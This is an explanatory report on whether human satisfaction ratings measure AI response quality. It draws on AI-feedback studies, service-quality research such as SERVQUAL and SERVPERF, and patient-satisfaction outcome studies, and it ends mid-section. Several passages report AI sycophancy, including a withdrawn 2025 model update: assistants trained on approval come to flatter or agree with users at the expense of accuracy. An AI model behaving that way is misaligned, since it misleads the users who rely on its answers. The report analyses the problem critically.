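# Do human satisfaction ratings measure the quality of AI responses?

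## What satisfaction ratings are and how AI developers use them

A satisfaction rating is a person's judgment of how much they like or approve of a service or response. Users of AI systems give one when they click a thumbs-up, enter a score or choose the better of two answers. Developers collect these ratings in large numbers and use them to train models, decide which version to release and compare models. They often treat the ratings as evidence of how good the responses are, although a person can dislike a response for reasons that have little to do with its faults.

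OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, comments on draft research papers and lets the author like or dislike each comment. An author might dislike a correct comment, such as one pointing out that a number in the text contradicts the paper's own table, because the criticism is unwelcome. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort all 283 disliked comments from thirteen weeks of public use by the likely reason for the dislike. The model put 63 of them (22.3%) in the category "Good catch, user disagreed", which was for points that were correct and worth fixing.

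Most of the other dislikes were deserved, according to the model, which classified 201 of the 283 disliked comments (71%) as flagging a non-existent problem, raising a trifle or demanding unreasonable detail. When Nguyen and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they also thought that some of the 63 good catches were minor. They did not sort the 407 liked comments this way, so their data cannot show how often authors liked a comment that was wrong.

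Users of general chatbots also resist being contradicted. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Whether the challenge was correct seemed to matter less. Users pushed back against 19.3% of the challenges that an AI judge rated correct and 23.8% of those it rated incorrect. This second comparison is uncertain, because another AI judge, labelling a smaller sample, produced a wider gap (about 14% against 27%). The study measured written objections rather than ratings, but the same resistance to contradiction could plausibly lead someone to press thumbs-down.

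### Forms of rating, and who gives them

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the most familiar form of satisfaction rating. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback from users, most commonly through thumbs. This report uses "thumbs data" to mean the clicks that chatbot users choose to give. Voting is optional, and it can be rare. Authors voted on only 690 of the 27,587 comments that OpenAIReview showed them, or 2.5%. Product design also skews the sample, since companies in Frik and colleagues' review almost always asked for negative feedback and asked for positive feedback much less often, or in less detail.

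A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show what the person is judging. When Frik and colleagues tested designs with 13 eBay users, the participants disagreed, even for simple features, about whether the buttons rated the text just generated or the whole feature. Some participants who were asked to imagine a serious fault, such as a harmful response, didn't use the buttons and looked for another way to report it.

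Scores record degrees of approval, and may run from one to five stars or come from a questionnaire. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), participants answered seven Likert questions (which have a graded scale of answers) about each AI response. The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and treated an average of 0.75 or more as liking the response and 0.25 or less as disliking it. Finer scales take more effort to use. The eBay users found a five-star scale unclear in scope and too detailed, and one complained of "too many shades of gray".

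A preference vote is a person's choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. Voters don't have to decide what deserves four stars, but a choice between only two options doesn't show whether both responses were excellent or both were poor. Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, addresses this by offering more options. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) describes the process. A visitor types a prompt, sees anonymous answers from two randomly assigned models, and can pick either one, declare a tie or call both bad. In the paper's sample of about 128,000 English-language votes, 17% were ties and 15% rejected both answers.

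Who does the rating also matters. The person who asked the question knows best what they wanted, but has a stake in the answer. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. The AI newsletter Interconnects argues that it probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the response. Paid annotators often have no such stake. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it uses crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

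Experts rate responses too, sometimes informally. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how experienced staff spend time with each new model before launch and judge how it feels to use, a practice the company calls "vibe checks". Other experts score a model against a rubric, which is a borderline case of a satisfaction rating because the criteria are fixed in advance. Experts can disagree. When Anthropic had specialists rate how much Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical weapons, two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it a score of 0.

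Finally, some raters read and score conversations they took no part in. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of automated evaluation, had three people score customer-service conversations on a seven-point scale and counted a score of 5 or more as satisfied. It checked separately whether the AI agent had completed the task. Raters like these don't have their own pride at stake, but they have to guess what would have pleased the customer.

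### Training, release tests and leaderboards

Developers seldom have people rate every response during training. Instead, they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as common and calls the second model a preference model. The assistant can pick up any habit of the raters, good or bad, that the reward model has learned to predict.

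To turn preference votes into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB)))

Here sA and sB are the scores of the two competitors, and P is the probability that a voter prefers A. If A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. A score is meaningful only relative to the other competitors' scores, because the predictions depend only on differences and adding ten points to every score would leave them unchanged.

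In practice, developers start with the votes and use a computer to find the scores that make those votes most probable. For a leaderboard, it finds one score per model. For a reward model, it adjusts a neural network that calculates a score from the prompt and the response, so the network can also score responses nobody has voted on. If A wins 73 of 100 votes against B, the fitted gap between their scores is about 1, whether the voters noticed that A was more accurate or liked its length, its headings or its agreement with them.

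Researchers use more elaborate models to try to separate the reasons behind users' votes. Fradkin and colleagues keep the same formula for the choice between two answers but calculate each answer's score from its accuracy as judged by another AI model, thirteen features such as length, tables and emoji, the model that wrote it, its position on the screen and the individual user's tastes. They need an outside judgment of accuracy because the votes don't include the reasons for them.

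Developers also use ratings to help decide which version of a model to release. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. OpenAI runs such tests after its safety checks and looks at thumbs data, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Its April 2025 update looked good in these tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become too sycophantic. Arena combines its visitors' voluntary votes into a public leaderboard of models from many companies.

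Human approval is now one training signal among several. OpenAI says its reward signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written specification, and whether users like them. It defends thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". The company also says that the relative weights of the signals shape the resulting behaviour, but it gives no figures for them.

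Other developers' descriptions are brief but consistent with this. Google's 2026 training data summary for the Gemma 4 models lists three kinds of data for the later stage of training: instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has the same list. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, includes preference data used during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, which is too general to show how much of it consists of ratings. Sharma and colleagues (two of the four work at Anthropic) write that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone, partly through synthetic data that developers generate from written principles, but that human feedback still plays "a central role".

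### Four meanings of quality

People who ask whether ratings measure quality may mean any of four things by "quality". The first is accuracy, or whether the statements in a response are true. The second is task completion, such as whether the program runs or the customer gets the refund. The third is the response's later effect on the user, who may learn something, make a poor decision or come to depend on the assistant. The fourth is fit with what the user wanted, including length, tone and level of detail.

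A single response can be accurate without being what the user needed. Besides the 63 good catches, the disliked comments on research papers included 49 that the AI judge classed as trivial nitpicks, meaning they were valid but minor. Disliking such a comment is mistaken as a verdict on its accuracy but fair as a verdict on whether it was what the author needed.

The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, measured accuracy and satisfaction separately. According to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*, 64% of the app users who answered a survey were satisfied overall and 73% found the tool useful. Internal checks against official guidance put accuracy at 90%, up from 76%, with an answer counted as accurate only if it fully met the official standard. The survey figures are percentages of people and the accuracy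 figures are percentages of answers, so they aren't directly comparable, and nobody could have worked out the accuracy figure from the survey.

Users usually rate an answer before experiencing its consequences. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. The researchers could rarely observe what users did next, so they mostly measured the potential for harm, and the finding does not establish that the conversations rated thumbs-up harmed users. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT helps people over longer periods, in addition to whether they "liked the answer in the moment".

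Ratings come closest to directly measuring fit, meaning how well a response matches what the user wanted. An expert can check facts and a computer can run a program, but the user knows best what they wanted. Ratings are still an imperfect measure of fit, because a user may ask for blunt criticism and then resent it, or press thumbs-down on a good answer out of annoyance with the product around it.

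### Indirect measures, confounders and construct validity

For the other three meanings, a rating is an indirect measure, which people record in place of what they want to know because they expect the two to rise and fall together. Indirect measures are common and often necessary. OpenAI, for example, describes its test sets in mathematics, coding and conversation as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". On that view, a user's judgment may be a more direct measure of usefulness than a test score.

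Ratings are an indirect measure of quality, so they mislead when a confounder, meaning something other than quality, raises or lowers them. Answer speed is an example. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that satisfaction increased when the developers simulated faster answers. Speed is a real merit in a service, and someone studying the whole experience would want the rating to reflect it. But speed is a confounder when the rating is used to judge accuracy, because the same answer is no more accurate when it arrives sooner.

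Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. It depends on how the measurement is used, so the same clicks can be good evidence of approval but poor evidence of truth. Clicks on OpenAIReview's "resolve" button, for example, can be a poor measure of how many comments were useful. Nguyen and colleagues provided the button so that authors could mark a comment as addressed, but authors resolved 41% of the comments they had disliked and only 24% of those they had liked. The researchers infer that some authors were using the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with.

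## Why service researchers separate satisfaction from quality

The distinction between satisfaction and quality comes from marketing research on services such as banking and appliance repair. A manufacturer can count the defects in a batch of goods before selling it. Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry explained in *A Conceptual Model of Service Quality and Its Implications for Future Research* (1985) why a service firm usually can't do the same. Services are largely intangible, they vary with the employee and the day, and many are produced only while the customer is there. The customer can also affect the quality, for example by how well they describe the haircut they want.

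Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1988) argued in *SERVQUAL* that where objective measures are missing, it is appropriate to measure what consumers perceive, so their solution was to ask customers. They defined perceived quality as the consumer's judgment of an entity's "overall excellence or superiority" and stated that it differs from objective quality. Much of the later literature follows them, so "service quality" in these papers often means quality as the customer perceives it.

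In service research, satisfaction is a customer's reaction to a particular encounter, while perceived quality is a longer-lasting opinion of how good the firm is. Both differ from a verified outcome, which is a result that someone can check without asking whether the customer was pleased, such as whether a bank statement was correct. A customer could give five stars to express either the reaction or the opinion, and the statement could still be wrong.

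### Satisfaction depends on expectations

Expectancy disconfirmation is the theory that satisfaction depends on the difference between what people expected and what they perceive they got. The marketing researcher Richard Oliver did much to develop it. Customers predict what will probably happen. Performance that seems better than predicted pleases them, and performance that seems worse disappoints them. In the 1981 definition that Parasuraman and colleagues quote from Oliver, this emotion combines with the customer's prior feelings, so satisfaction isn't simply the difference between performance and prediction. Still, two guests can stay in identical rooms and leave with different levels of satisfaction because only one expected a sea view.

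Parasuraman and colleagues heard similar stories when they ran twelve focus groups with users of banks, credit cards, securities brokers and repair firms. One woman rated a repair as excellent because the repairman had also explained what had gone wrong and how she could fix it herself next time, which was more than she expected. A man was angry that his bank would not cash a payroll check postdated by one day. When another participant pointed out that the law prevented the bank from cashing it, the man replied that nobody at the bank had told him that. He had judged the service poor because he thought the bank was unwilling to cash the check.

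Advertising also affects expectations. If a firm promises more than it can deliver, the 1985 model predicts that customers will expect more at first and then think less of the service. By the same logic, a firm could raise its scores by promising less, without changing its service. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell that firm from one whose service improved.

Satisfaction is also shorter-lived than an opinion of the firm. Oliver wrote that it "soon decays into one's overall attitude toward purchasing products". Participants in the focus groups recalled times when they were satisfied with a specific service but did not think the firm was of high quality. These recollections are direct evidence that people can judge the two separately, but there are only a few of them, and they can't show how often the judgments differ.

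### How SERVQUAL scores a service

SERVQUAL is a questionnaire made up of 22 pairs of statements. In the first half, customers say what firms of a certain type, such as banks, should offer. In the second half they say how one particular firm performs on the same points. They answer each statement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researcher reverses the scores of negatively worded statements. For each pair, the quality score is

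Q = P - E

where P is the perception and E is the expectation. Q can run from -6 to +6, and zero means that the firm performs exactly as the customer thinks it should. Averaging the pairs gives a score for each of five dimensions: tangibles (premises, equipment and staff appearance), reliability, responsiveness, assurance (knowledge and courtesy that inspire trust) and empathy.

The developers began with 97 pairs of statements and tested them on 200 people recruited in a shopping mall. They repeatedly dropped statements that didn't correlate with the others in their group or that fitted several dimensions. They then surveyed 200 customers of each of four large companies and cut the list further. This procedure favours statements that make sense for every kind of service, and the developers acknowledged that it may have removed good statements that applied only to some services.

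Subtracting expectations from perceptions can reverse a ranking. Suppose guests at hotel A expect a 6 and rate its performance 5, while guests at hotel B expect a 3 and rate its performance 4. Hotel A scores 5 - 6 = -1 and hotel B scores 4 - 3 = +1, so hotel B ranks higher even though its guests rated its performance lower.

The reversal needs different expectations, however, and SERVQUAL restricts how these can arise. It asks about the whole category of firm, so a person who compares two hotels of the same type answers the expectation questions only once. The same E then applies to both hotels and cancels out:

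(PA - E) - (PB - E) = PA - PB

One person using SERVQUAL this way would therefore always score A higher if they perceived A as better. The scores reverse only if the hotels attract guests with different standards, such as seasoned business travellers and first-time tourists, or if the hotels belong to different categories. Oliver's theory allows the reversal more easily because it defines expectations as predictions about a particular event. The same traveller can predict a superb stay at a grand hotel and a dismal one at a roadside motel, yet end up more satisfied with the motel.

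Parasuraman and colleagues insisted that an "expectation" in SERVQUAL is what the customer thinks a firm should do, whereas in satisfaction research it is what the customer thinks a firm would do. People can set the SERVQUAL standard very high. Because the score is the customer's rating of the firm minus the expectation, someone who answers 7 on the seven-point expectation scale can never give a score above zero. A firm rated 2 by a customer who expects 2 also gets the same score as a firm rated 7 by a customer who expects 7.

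In the developers' own surveys, customers who called their company excellent had higher combined scores than those who called it good, but the paper describes the higher scores as "less negative". These customers seem to have called a company excellent while rating it, on average, below what they thought such companies should offer. Under the 1985 model, a service that falls short of expectations is "less than satisfactory". The most likely explanation is that people treat "should" as an ideal and are content with a firm that comes near it. If so, a score of zero is a poor dividing line between good and bad service.

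### The dispute over subtracting expectations

Joseph Cronin and Steven Taylor objected in *Measuring Service Quality* (1992) that the prevailing way of measuring service quality "confounds satisfaction and attitude". SERVQUAL's developers had defined quality as a lasting attitude and satisfaction as a reaction that depends on whether service is better or worse than expected. But they measured quality by subtracting customers' expectations from their perceptions, a calculation that fits their definition of satisfaction. A low score could therefore come from a poor opinion of the firm or from a high standard that hardly any firm would meet. Cronin and Taylor proposed dropping the questions about expectations.

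Cronin and Taylor's alternative, SERVPERF, keeps only the 22 statements about performance, which halves the number of questions. Hotel A now scores 5 and hotel B scores 4, so the ranking matches what the guests perceived. Cronin and Taylor surveyed customers of banks, pest control firms, dry cleaners and fast-food restaurants, and found that SERVPERF explained more of the variation in customers' overall ratings of quality than SERVQUAL did. They concluded that a performance-based measure "may be an improved means" of measuring service quality.

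That result shows only which questionnaire better predicts customers' overall ratings, which are also perceptions. The test did not examine whether either questionnaire predicts actual results, such as whether the bank kept accurate records or the pest control company kept pests away.

SERVQUAL's developers thought that satisfying encounters add up over time to an opinion that the firm is good. In Cronin and Taylor's 1992 results, perceived quality instead appeared to lead to satisfaction, and satisfaction had more effect than quality on whether customers intended to buy again. Surveys that ask about everything at one sitting are weak evidence of which comes first. Both accounts could be partly right, because a good opinion of a bank can affect how satisfied a customer is with the next visit, and that visit can then change the opinion.

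Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry replied in 1994, in *Reassessment of Expectations as a Comparison Standard in Measuring Service Quality*. They questioned whether many of the criticisms were valid or serious, and argued that comparing ratings with expectations is more useful for identifying what to improve. Suppose customers rate a bank 5 for both its decor and the accuracy of its records, but think banks should score 4 for decor and 7 for accuracy. SERVPERF gives both a 5, while SERVQUAL gives decor +1 and accuracy -2, so the manager knows which to fix first. Kevin Elliott, a marketing researcher who compared the two scales, also found that SERVQUAL may help managers more in diagnosing problems when they make strategic decisions.

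The two critics answered in the same issue of the *Journal of Marketing* that neither the reply's reasoning nor the newer research supported its main objections. The disagreement is partly about what the survey is for. If a manager wants to rank two branches by what customers think of them, subtracting expectations makes the survey longer and risks reversing the ranking misleadingly. Measuring expectations can help a manager decide what to repair by showing where customers' standards are highest, although the manager could also learn this by asking customers which features matter most.

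Other researchers have tried to account for expectations without subtracting them from ratings of the service. Mai and Ness (2006) list three ways of measuring perceived quality: asking for a rating from very poor to very good, asking whether the service was much worse or much better than expected, and calculating the difference between separate answers about expectations and the service. They also discuss when to ask. Researchers can ask about expectations before the service and measure quality afterwards. SERVQUAL's respondents had used the service within the past three months and filled in both halves of the questionnaire together, so their experience could have influenced the standards they reported.

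Francis Buttle reviewed the objections to SERVQUAL in 1996. He argued that there was little evidence that customers judge quality by calculating a gap between perceptions and expectations, that people could interpret "expectations" in several ways, and that the five dimensions were not consistent across industries. He also objected that SERVQUAL focuses on how a service is delivered and neglects its outcome. The questionnaire stayed in use despite these criticisms, and Riadh Ladhari still judged it useful in a 2009 review of twenty years of research. But Buttle's objection about outcomes applies equally to SERVPERF, which uses the same 22 performance statements.

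### What customers receive and how they receive it

Christian Grönroos, a Finnish marketing researcher, had already named the two sides of that objection. Technical quality is what the customer receives, and functional quality is how the firm delivers it. Grönroos used the distinction in a 1982 book and developed it in *A Service Quality Model and Its Marketing Implications* (1984). In a restaurant, the meal is part of technical quality, while courtesy, attentiveness and promptness are part of functional quality. For a repair, technical quality depends on whether the appliance works.

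Most of SERVQUAL's 22 pairs of statements concern the functional side. Five pairs cover reliability, which the developers define as performing the promised service "dependably and accurately". The other 17 cover premises, promptness, courtesy, trust and individual attention, although the assurance statements also touch on what employees know. A firm with polite staff and attractive offices could score well on most of the questionnaire while making mistakes in its main task.

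A provider's manner is part of the service, and often an important part. The woman who learned how to repair her appliance received useful knowledge as well as friendly treatment, so technical and functional quality can be hard to separate. Manner, like the speed of GOV.UK Chat's answers, is a confounder only when the score is used as evidence of something else, such as whether the repair was sound.

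Functional quality can also dominate ratings because it is easier to see. A customer notices at once whether a mechanic is polite but may never find out whether the brakes needed replacing. Economists sort the properties of goods and services by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson separated search properties, such as colour and price, which buyers can check before purchase, from experience properties, such as taste, which they discover by using the product. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards.

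Appendix removal is a standard example. The operation is necessary if the appendix is diseased, but a patient with a healthy one pays for surgery and takes its risks for nothing. Either way, the patient recovers and feels no difference that would reveal whether the operation was needed. Patients can accurately report that the surgeon was kind and the ward was quiet, but a satisfaction score built on those reports can't distinguish necessary operations from unnecessary ones.

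Whether a quality is a credence quality depends on what the buyer knows. A trained mechanic could inspect another mechanic's work on the brakes, and a pathologist could examine the appendix, so a different judge or test can sometimes assess what the customer lacks the skills to judge. Time alone doesn't always solve the problem. A customer may eventually notice a faulty brake on a hill and then have a better-informed opinion, but a needless replacement may work perfectly for years, giving the customer no reason to suspect it was unnecessary.

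Parasuraman and colleagues applied this classification to the ten criteria of quality from their focus groups. They judged that customers can know two of them, tangibles and credibility, before buying. Six more, such as courtesy and reliability, were experience properties. They thought competence and security were probably credence properties. They proposed that customers typically rely on experience properties, because so little is visible beforehand and credence properties are too hard to evaluate. If they are right, customers judge quality mostly by what they can observe, and a firm's competence affects their judgment only through its visible effects.

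Their interviews with executives include a security example from a brokerage that prohibited its employees from trading on the firm's information for their own accounts during the first 48 hours. The firm did not tell customers about the rule, and brokerage customers in the focus groups suspected that brokers kept the good deals for themselves. The rule protected customers without improving their opinion. Telling them about it could raise the firm's scores without changing the protection.

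Satisfaction can still be evidence of technical quality. If careful surgeons also tend to explain things well, patients who judge only the explanations will give careful surgeons higher scores. The link between scores and careful surgery weakens if a hospital teaches its careless surgeons to explain things well. The theory of credence qualities identifies where ratings may fail, but researchers can establish how often they fail only by comparing ratings with outcomes, as they have done in hospitals and classrooms.

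### Who answers, and how the question is worded

Satisfaction surveys can mislead even when customers can judge the service. In *Measuring Customer Satisfaction* (1992), Robert Peterson and William Wilson asked whether the high scores that firms report are real or an artefact of the survey. They found that scores in many studies bunch near the top of the scale, and that results can depend on how many people reply, whether they answer an interviewer or fill in a printed form, and whether they are asked how satisfied or how dissatisfied they are.

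A satisfaction score can change greatly depending on which customers choose to reply. Suppose a firm has 100 customers, of whom 80 are satisfied and 20 are not. If 10% of the satisfied customers and 30% of the dissatisfied ones reply, the firm receives eight satisfied answers and six dissatisfied ones, and reports 57% satisfaction. If the response rates are reversed, it receives 24 satisfied answers and two dissatisfied ones, and reports 92%. The service and the customers' opinions are the same in both cases. A larger survey with the same response rates would have a smaller margin of error but the same bias.

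Wording can shift answers because people take it as a hint about what kind of answer is normal. "How satisfied were you?" prompts people to recall what went well, and "How dissatisfied were you?" prompts them to recall complaints. Politeness may also shift answers when a person asks the question aloud. Two firms that use different wording or survey methods can therefore report different satisfaction levels even if their customers feel the same.

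When nearly everyone chooses the highest marks, a questionnaire also can't distinguish a good service from an outstanding one, and a few unhappy customers can decide which of two firms has the higher average. When Parasuraman and colleagues asked customers to rate a company's overall quality as excellent, good, fair or poor, so few chose "poor" that the researchers had to combine it with "fair".

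High scores may also accurately reflect the opinions of the customers surveyed. People who dislike a bank tend to leave it, so a survey of current customers will reach mostly satisfied people. The SERVQUAL surveys recruited recent users, so they left out people who had given up on the company earlier.

These biases distort absolute scores more than comparisons. If a survey inflates every branch's score by ten points, the branches' ranking and the gaps between them stay the same. Comparisons become misleading when the bias differs between branches, for instance when one sends its questionnaire to every customer and another gives it only to customers who look pleased. Changing a survey's wording or method can also change the bias, so a manager who tracks scores over time has reason to keep both fixed.

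### One popular sentence, two claims

General introductions to service quality sometimes summarize the argument by calling customer satisfaction an indirect measure of service quality. This combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that satisfaction with an encounter differs from a customer's overall perception of quality. The second is that a customer's perception, however researchers measure it, differs from verified outcomes.

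Expectancy disconfirmation and the focus groups support the claim that satisfaction differs from perceived quality. The difference is probably modest in practice, because studies generally find that the two rise and fall together, and researchers still disagree about which causes which. The claim is also largely about customers' attitudes, so proving it would not show whether either satisfaction or perceived quality matches what the firm delivered.

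The argument that perceptions differ from outcomes rests on cases like the appendix, the bank's legal obligation and the brokers' 48-hour rule. SERVQUAL wasn't built to test that argument and can't, so it isn't proof that satisfied people misjudge results. To validate the questionnaire, its developers compared the scores with customers' overall ratings of the company, whether they would recommend it and whether they had ever reported a problem. These were sensible checks on a measure of perceived quality, but all three were answers from the same customers.

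The popular sentence has no obvious originator. An early version of the idea appears in the management article *It is of no use...!* (1991), which calls the customer satisfaction survey an indicator and says firms must correlate it with measures of actual performance. The article is about the gap between perceptions and outcomes. Lisch, in *Measuring Service Performance* (2014), complains that many studies of quality and satisfaction "deliver artefacts rather than facts". Lisch is criticizing poor research methods, and a firm that corrected them could still have only an accurate record of opinions. The textbook *Understanding Service Consumers* (2024) also separates the two concepts, in a section titled "Customer Satisfaction versus Service Quality".

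Some researchers define quality as the customer's assessment. Robert Lewis and Bernard Booms wrote in 1983 that delivering quality service means "conforming to customer expectations on a consistent basis". On this view, whether a haircut is good depends only on whether the customer is happy with it after seeing it, and a manager who disagrees has confused their own taste with the customer's.

Parasuraman and colleagues found evidence for this view when they compared executives with customers. Executives sometimes misunderstood what good service was. Every focus group on banking and brokerage raised privacy as a crucial concern, but executives rarely mentioned it. Executives' comments mostly treated a firm's size as a strength, while customers associated good repairs with small independent shops. The companies had formal standards, such as answering at least 90% of calls within ten seconds,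 but a bank could meet that standard and still make customers discuss their debts where people in the queue could hear. An internal performance measure is therefore also indirect if it leaves out something customers need.

Customers' judgments have the most authority on comfort, privacy and taste, where pleasing the customer is much of the purpose. They have less on whether a bill was correct, since customers can overlook an error, and none on whether an appendix was diseased. A single service usually involves all of these kinds of question, so it makes little sense to accept or reject customers' judgments of it as a whole.

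An indirect measure can still be a good one. A mercury thermometer measures temperature through the length of a column of liquid, and it works well because the length closely tracks the temperature. In the SERVQUAL surveys, reliability was the strongest predictor of customers' overall rating at all four companies, with standardised coefficients (which put the dimensions on a common scale) from 0.33 to 0.54. The coefficients for assurance, the next most important dimension, ranged from 0.13 to 0.17. This pattern would be unlikely if charm and decor had determined customers' opinions.

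In the same surveys, customers who had never reported a problem to the company gave it higher scores than those who had. Real failures probably explain part of that difference, since something usually has to go wrong before a customer complains. But customers supplied both the reliability scores and the reports of problems, and someone who already disliked the company might have rated its reliability lower and complained more readily. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed the company's own records of missed appointments and wrong bills.

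## Satisfaction checked against outcomes in hospitals, classrooms and product reviews

Hospitals and universities keep independent records of a kind that SERVQUAL's developers lacked. Researchers can compare patients' ratings with medical charts and death records, students' ratings with their exam results in later courses, and shoppers' online star ratings with product testers' findings. The results conflict, partly because researchers have chosen different outcomes, asked for ratings at different times, and compared either individuals or whole institutions.

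### Satisfied patients and death rates

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) found that, among American adults who had recently seen a doctor, the most satisfied were more likely to die over the next few years than the least satisfied. The data came from a national survey that interviews each participant over two years. In the first year, participants reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated all their health care from 0 to 10.

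The researchers combined the five answers into one score and divided people into four groups. They examined second-year spending and hospital use for 51,946 people. They also had death records for 36,428 of them, covering an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 people died.

After adjustment for age, income, insurance, chronic disease, self-reported health and earlier use of care, the most satisfied group had 8.8% higher health care costs and 9.1% higher prescription drug costs than the least satisfied group. Their odds of a hospital admission were 12% higher. Their death rate during the follow-up was 26% higher (hazard ratio 1.26), with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 53%.

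Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do little good and some harm. They cited research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order services such as advanced scans for acute back pain. But they couldn't tell which treatments were unnecessary. They also cited studies in which doctors refused a request and still kept the patient satisfied by addressing the concern behind it.

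Serious illness could also explain the result. Very sick people may rely on their doctors more and appreciate them more, and they are more likely to die whatever the doctors do. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) proposed several methodological reasons why patients with better experiences might have higher spending and mortality. Fenton and colleagues had tried to rule out illness by repeating the analysis without patients who reported poor health and three or more chronic diseases. The hazard ratio rose to 1.44 instead of falling. The most satisfied patients also reported better physical and mental health on average, which is hard to reconcile with their being sicker, unless they overrated their own health.

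Much of the same team returned to the question with more data. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) analysed 92,952 people, 907 of whom died during their two years in the survey. When the researchers adjusted only for social characteristics such as age, sex and income, satisfaction had no clear association with death (the odds ratio for the most satisfied group was 0.91, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.14). The odds ratio rose to 1.57 when they added self-reported health, and was 1.59 when they also added smoking, chronic conditions and use of health care.

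Jerant and colleagues took this as evidence against the illness explanation, since adjusting for illness should have weakened a link that illness had caused. But the jump could also come from differences in how people answer questions. Suppose two patients both call their health "good", but one tends to describe everything favourably. That patient is probably sicker, and is also more likely to rate doctors highly. Comparing people with equal self-reported health would then make satisfaction look dangerous even if it had no effect. This explanation is also unproven, because the link persisted after the researchers accounted for hospital stays and prescriptions, which depend less on how cheerfully someone answers.

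The association also appeared only in women. Jerant and colleagues hadn't predicted that and advised caution about it. If doctors' eagerness to please were harming patients, it isn't obvious why it would harm only women.

Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, reanalysed the data from 2000 to 2005 and separated deaths that medical care might have prevented from the rest. Satisfaction was significantly associated with the other deaths, but not with the preventable ones. One would expect the opposite if satisfied patients were dying of poor care.

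However, there may have been too few preventable deaths to reveal a link. Slides from UCLA give hazard ratios of 1.27 and 1.28 for preventable deaths in the two middle satisfaction groups, compared with 1.07 and 0.96 for other deaths, but none of the four was statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues also found that more than half of the respondents moved to a different satisfaction group within a year, so a single year's rating is a poor guide to the care someone received over the next several years. Nobody has established why satisfaction and mortality are linked in this survey. If high ratings identified better medicine, satisfied patients might be expected to live longer, but none of the three analyses clearly found that they did.

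### Ratings and recommended care

Death depends on much besides medical care, and patients' charts show more directly what doctors did. *Patients' global ratings of their health care* (Chang et al., 2006) studied 236 members of two American managed-care plans who were aged 65 or over and at risk of declining health. It used charts and interviews to check 13 months of care against 207 quality indicators for 22 conditions, including pneumonia, heart disease and urinary incontinence, and compared the results with each patient's overall rating.

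According to RAND (2006), the research organisation that helped to lead the study, the patients rated their care about 9 out of 10 on average but received recommended care only 55% of the time. This contrast doesn't prove much by itself, since the two numbers are on different scales and nobody knows what rating a patient should give for 55%. It matters more whether patients who received more of the recommended care gave higher ratings.

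Chang and colleagues found no significant association between patients' ratings and the technical quality of their care after accounting for patient and clinical factors, but better communication did go with higher ratings. The sample was small and the average rating was close to the maximum, so the researchers could have missed a modest link with technical quality. Still, they found the link with communication in the same sample, which suggests that these patients' ratings depended more on how doctors talked to them than on whether the doctors followed recommendations.

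Patients would have had trouble noticing many of the failures. If a doctor doesn't order a recommended blood test, the patient avoids a needle and may never learn that the test was recommended. Unlike the doctor's explanations, technical care of this kind is a credence quality for most patients, meaning they can't readily judge it even after receiving it.

### Hospitals compared with one another

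Ratings look more informative when researchers compare hospitals instead of individual patients. Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary (2010) used the standard American survey of hospital patients (HCAHPS) to compare patients' opinions with technical performance at 927 hospitals. Patients' overall ratings and their willingness to recommend the hospital correlated with technical performance for surgery and for every medical condition the study examined. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.63, which means that the patient measures shared between about 2% and 40% of their variation with technical performance (the square of the correlation).

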